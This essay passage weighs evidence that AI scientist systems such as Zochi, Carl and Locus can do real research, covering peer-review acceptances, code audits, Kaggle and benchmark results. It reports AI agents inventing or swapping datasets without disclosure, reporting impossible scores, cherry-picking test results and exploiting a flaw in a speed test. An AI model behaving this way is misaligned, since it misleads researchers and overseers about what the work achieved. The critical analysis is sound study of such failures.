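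Acceptance at a main conference is evidence of a person's research ability partly because people write slowly. A student who submits two papers a year for five years makes ten attempts. If each had only a 2 per cent chance of acceptance, the student would have an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one in. Most students this weak would have no papers accepted in that time, so an acceptance suggests that the student is better than that.

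Zochi, by contrast, needs only days to write a paper, according to Intology. At three days each, one copy could write about 120 in a year. With the same 2 per cent chance per paper, the probability that at least one would be accepted is 91 per cent. A weak system can therefore be almost certain to produce an acceptable paper, though its staff would still have to find it. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience hoped to run "potentially hundreds of thousands" of automated researchers at once. At that scale, nearly any success rate above zero would yield some accepted papers. ACL's new limit of 20 submissions per author restricts how many papers a company can submit, but the company could still generate many more and discard the rest beforehand.

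A person's paper also usually comes with more evidence of ability. A doctoral student has a supervisor who has watched the work develop, gives talks, answers questions and defends a thesis that normally covers several projects. A person who can design one sound experiment can generally also explain why it is sound and notice when the next one goes wrong. Because these abilities tend to go together in people, an employer can infer several of them from one paper. An AI system can have some of them without the others, as the high scores for clarity and low scores for soundness suggest.

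*What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) makes this argument about publication records in general. Counts of papers and citations have served as proxies for a researcher's contribution, but they could stop doing so once AI systems can produce passable papers in bulk. These proxies were never very good, even for human researchers. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence concluded from the NeurIPS data that the field should rely less on publications at top conferences when assessing individual researchers.

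The double standard would disappear if companies chose the papers at random. Suppose Intology had submitted three randomly chosen finished papers by Zochi to a main conference, with the organisers' agreement. An average submitter would have all three accepted less than 1 per cent of the time. Three acceptances would therefore be far better evidence of ability than one hand-picked acceptance, and reviewers would have only two more papers to read. They would also be evidence about Zochi's usual work, which is what a term like "PhD-level" describes.

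### What the acceptances establish

The workshop acceptances show that, by early 2025, AI scientist systems could produce papers that reviewers found good enough for venues that accept most submissions. This was new. Testers of Sakana AI's first system had found unfinished sections and made-up results, and many people in the field would have expected human reviewers to reject such papers.

The ACL acceptance establishes a stronger conclusion, that Zochi, with people supervising it, produced at least one paper that could compete in a process that rejects most submissions. This is true however many papers Intology discarded to find *Tempest*, though discarding 50 would mean its system was unreliable. For some purposes the best paper matters more than the typical one. A company that can generate papers for a few hundred dollars each and recognise a good one could make a useful contribution with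 a system that usually fails.

The acceptances are also consistent with systems that fell well short of a trained researcher. Sakana AI's team, which reported all three of its submissions, was more modest about a similar workshop result. It wrote in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that its system could not yet meet the standards of top conferences, or consistently meet even those of workshops. Zochi had met the standards of a top conference once. Only Intology can report its success rate, which would show whether it could do so consistently.

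## Evidence of research ability from outside peer review

Even a published success rate for Zochi would depend on reviewers' opinions of its finished papers. Without relying on those opinions, auditors can go through a system's code and logs, a benchmark can score its results on a fixed task, and researchers can give the same problem to AI and to human experts. Apart from Young's rerun of the *Tempest* code, no such test appears to cover the versions of Carl and Zochi that wrote the 2025 papers, so the rest of the evidence comes from other systems and later ones.

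### Audits of code and logs

The most detailed audit so far is *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), in which Nihar Shah's group found invented datasets and impossible scores. The group examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, the Sakana AI system that wrote the accepted workshop paper. Both are open source, unlike Carl and Zochi.

The researchers invented a puzzle so that the systems couldn't rely on anything their language models had memorised. Each example is a row of symbols in up to four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The system had to devise an algorithm that learned the rule from 20,000 labelled examples, then report its accuracy on 10,000 others.

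The researchers added the noise as a trap, flipping 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels without telling the systems. An algorithm that has learned the rule perfectly is marked wrong on every flipped example, so it scores 80 or 70 per cent. With this many examples, luck might add a few tenths of a point, but not 20 points. A much higher score means the system either learned from the test labels or tested its algorithm on something else.

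Each system completed 20 runs. These are the ones in which Luo and colleagues found irregular data:

| System | Labels flipped | Ceiling | Reported accuracy | Data the system used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 20% | 80% | 80.30% | Subset or invented |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 20% | 80% | 100% | Subset or invented |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 20% | 80% | 100% | Subset or invented |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 30% | 70% | 97.48% | Subset or invented |
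| The AI Scientist-v2 | 30% | 70% | 100% | Subset or invented |
| Agent Laboratory | 30% | 70% | 71.00% | Subset |
| Agent Laboratory | 30% | 70% | 66.00% | Invented |

Both systems had replaced the data with something smaller or easier to handle, but neither had accessed the test labels. The reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and Sakana AI's system sometimes failed to disclose it too.

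The last row is the most worrying because its score of 66 per cent is below the ceiling and looks ordinary. Even a reviewer who knew about the flipped labels would have had no reason to suspect invented data. There were also plainer failures, such as the five of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs that scored within half a point of 50 per cent, the result expected from random guessing.

In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They gave each system's selection step five candidate projects, ranked by their results on the training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. Sakana AI's system had never chosen that project before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

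Picking the method with the best test score inflates the reported score, even if none of the scores is made up. Suppose a system tries five methods on a test of 100 questions, and each method would get 70 per cent right in the long run. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, and the best of five scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. The system would report about 75 per cent instead of 70. Zochi's AlpacaEval score may be too high for the same reason.

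The audit found no sign that the systems picked whichever accuracy measure made their results look best, although the order in which the instructions listed the measures affected their choice. When asked to choose 4 of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. Sakana AI's system tended to choose easy ones, but only if it could see the best published score for each.

Luo and colleagues tested what an auditor needs to see by having a language model look for four kinds of fault. They gave it 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty, and planted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74 per cent when also given the logs and code. A human expert might detect more from the paper alone, but the comparison supports Shah's call for audits of logs and code.

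People would still need to check the papers that such an audit flagged. The model flagged 78 per cent of the faulty projects, but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. If 10 papers in 100 had a given fault, it would flag about 8 of them and 27 sound papers, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

How far these findings apply to Carl and Zochi is unclear. According to Luo and colleagues, both systems require human experts to verify the work before the experiments, before the writing, and after the writing. A person who read the code during the second check should notice an invented dataset. Cowan told Undark that Carl's built-in standards include making its work reproducible and preventing plagiarism and false attribution. No outsider has published a test of whether the checks or the standards work.

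Miyai and colleagues object that the audit covered early systems without modern coding tools. Their own system, Jr. AI Scientist, uses Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It also has an easier task, since it starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness and tries to improve on the method. An AI reviewer gave its papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for papers by three earlier systems.

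Miyai and colleagues nevertheless list related difficulties with their system in citing work properly, interpreting results and detecting fabricated descriptions. They also warn that a system could learn to raise its review score without doing better research. The fabrication occurred even though their design makes it harder to invent numbers. The coding agent can write programs, but only the surrounding software can run them and record the output. False claims can therefore enter the written account of the experiments more easily than the recorded results.

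The design also has a weakness of the kind that Luo and colleagues measured. The system keeps modifying its method until it beats the published one, for up to 50 attempts. If each worthless change had a 5 per cent chance of appearing to win by luck, the chance of at least one false win in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent. A fresh test at the end would expose most of these false improvements.

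However, a system can write an unreliable paper about a good result. *ScientistOne* compared several AI scientist systems on five problems for which human experts had already published solutions. It reran the systems' code instead of using the scores in their papers. In the best of three attempts, every system matched or beat the human solution on all five problems, including Sakana AI's, whose papers often misreported or cherry-picked the numbers. Anyone who judged these systems by their papers alone would have trusted false figures and missed a real ability to solve problems.

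### Autoscience's silver medal

A contest with automatic scoring can test a system without relying on a paper, which may be unreliable. In March 2026, Autoscience announced that its system had won a silver medal against 3,300 teams in Santa 2025, a contest on the data science competition website Kaggle. The company said this was the first time a fully autonomous system had placed in a live, featured Kaggle competition. Buntz reported the medal and quoted Cowan calling it "a very serious proof point that this stuff works".

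The contest offered $50,000 in prizes for packing Christmas trees as tightly as possible without overlaps, in groups of 1 to 200. Contestants submitted a position and an angle for each tree. A computer can check such an answer exactly, so contestants can't gain from a persuasive write-up or invented data. Under Kaggle's usual rules, silver in a contest this large goes to roughly the 17th through 165th teams, well ahead of most of the field.

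The announcement misleadingly calls Santa 2025 a machine learning competition. CLIST's *Santa 2025*, a page that tracks the standings, labels it as optimisation. Contestants searched for good arrangements of shapes and didn't have to train a model that works on new data. They also didn't have to find a question worth asking, compare their method fairly with earlier ones or explain why it worked, all of which a research paper requires.

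It is also unclear how Autoscience's system produced its entry. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience finds it useful to have 100 systems work independently on the same goal and to take the best result. Cowan was describing the company's general approach, but if Autoscience entered the contest this way, the medal reflects the best of 100 attempts. That is legitimate in a packing contest, where only the best arrangement counts, but it is weak evidence of how well a typical attempt does. Kaggle contestants also often share working solutions during a contest, and Autoscience hasn't said whether its system started from one.

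Kaggle's scoring measures how good an arrangement is but doesn't show who or what found it, so the claim of full autonomy depends on Autoscience's own account. In its announcement, the company doesn't give the team's name or exact rank, and it credits its "system" without naming Carl.

### Intology's Locus

In a thread on X on 19 November 2025, Intology (2025) introduced Locus, its next system after Zochi, as the first AI system to outperform human experts at AI research and development. The company based this claim on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning, and said Locus had achieved "superhuman results" on it with the same resources as people.

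In the thread, Intology gives no scores and doesn't explain what "the same resources" means. Intology also wrote that Locus works for several days at a time, whereas *XScientist* (2026), a paper on keeping records of automated research, describes RE-Bench as an eight-hour test with a measured expert result for comparison. Intology may have limited Locus to eight hours, or it may have compared a longer run with the best of several eight-hour attempts by people. In the second case, the total time would be the same, but each person would have started from scratch while Locus built on its own progress.

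Sceptics objected at the time that Intology had published no paper, hadn't named the underlying language model and had reported results that almost no one outside the company had checked. They were also wary of its claim that Locus had made some GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, up to 100 times faster. Sakana AI had announced similar speed-ups earlier that year, and its system turned out to have exploited a flaw in the test.

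Intology's later results are better documented. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. In the contest's history, Locus and a person share credit for one of these records, which used a more efficient kernel. The improvement is real but modest. Anyone can inspect the code, but the number of failed attempts behind it isn't public.

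The best evidence for Locus comes from PostTrainBench, which is close to the subject of Zochi's fine-tuning paper. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets a small language model, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model by any training method, with no starter code or human help. The final score averages over four models and seven tests.

In August 2026, a new version of Locus scored 44.7 per cent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 5 powered Locus in this test. Opus 5 without Intology's software scored 34.1 per cent, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8. Intology says that the benchmark's creators verified the results and checked for cheating and for test questions in the training data. This is much better support than Intology offered for its RE-Bench claim, and the 10.6-point gain over Opus 5 alone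 shows that its software adds a lot to the model.

Locus still scored below the benchmark's human baseline of 51.1 per cent. Intology then built a variant of the benchmark without the usual limits on time and hardware. Locus scored 51.6 per cent on it, using more than 4,000 H100 hours. That is more than 400 times the allowance for a standard ten-hour run, though the total may cover several runs. Intology claims that the resulting models "collectively" surpass the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which people had trained to follow instructions. If "collectively" means that Locus trained a separate model for each test, it had an easier job than the people who made one model for everything, because they had to deal with interference between skills, the problem that Zochi's paper addresses.

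Intology has also published a test of other companies' coding agents. On its benchmark, *NanoGPT-Bench*, Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered only 9.3 per cent of the progress people had made on the same problems. The agents used most of their computing power to adjust settings and seldom tried new algorithms. Intology sells a competing approach, so it had an interest in showing that general-purpose agents fall short, but the finding is still a warning that an agent can raise a score without having a new idea.

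### Comparisons with experts

Locus passed the human baseline only with a huge amount of computing power, so a fair comparison with experts has to include cost. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which allows a rough comparison, each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. AI agents spent more than $10,000 on the same problem in preliminary runs reported in July 2026. The resulting estimate was that people become better value than the agents at a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000, so the agents had an advantage only on cheap improvements, if they had one at all.

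Deciding which idea is worth trying is a separate skill, and researchers have no score to guide them at that stage. Anthropic tested this skill with a benchmark called TASTE, in which models predicted which proposal experienced safety researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Another researcher would agree with those preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original test, was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model was barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly worse than a researcher.

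The results in *ScientistOne* and on PostTrainBench show that AI can now do substantial research, and that it can match or beat human experts on some well-defined problems. They don't show that Carl or Zochi could do the same in early 2025, because language models have improved quickly since then. On PostTrainBench, according to Clark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025, and the best model scored 23.2 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By August, Opus 5 had reached 34.1 per cent. Carl's and Zochi's first papers came before all of these scores. How well either system would have done is still unknown, because the surrounding software can also add a lot, as the results for Locus show.

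Testing the original systems may no longer be possible. When Luo and colleagues audited The AI Scientist-v2 in 2025, they had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote its code, because Anthropic had retired it. Carl and Zochi also depended on language models. If those have been withdrawn too, even Autoscience and Intology couldn't run the versions that wrote the accepted papers.
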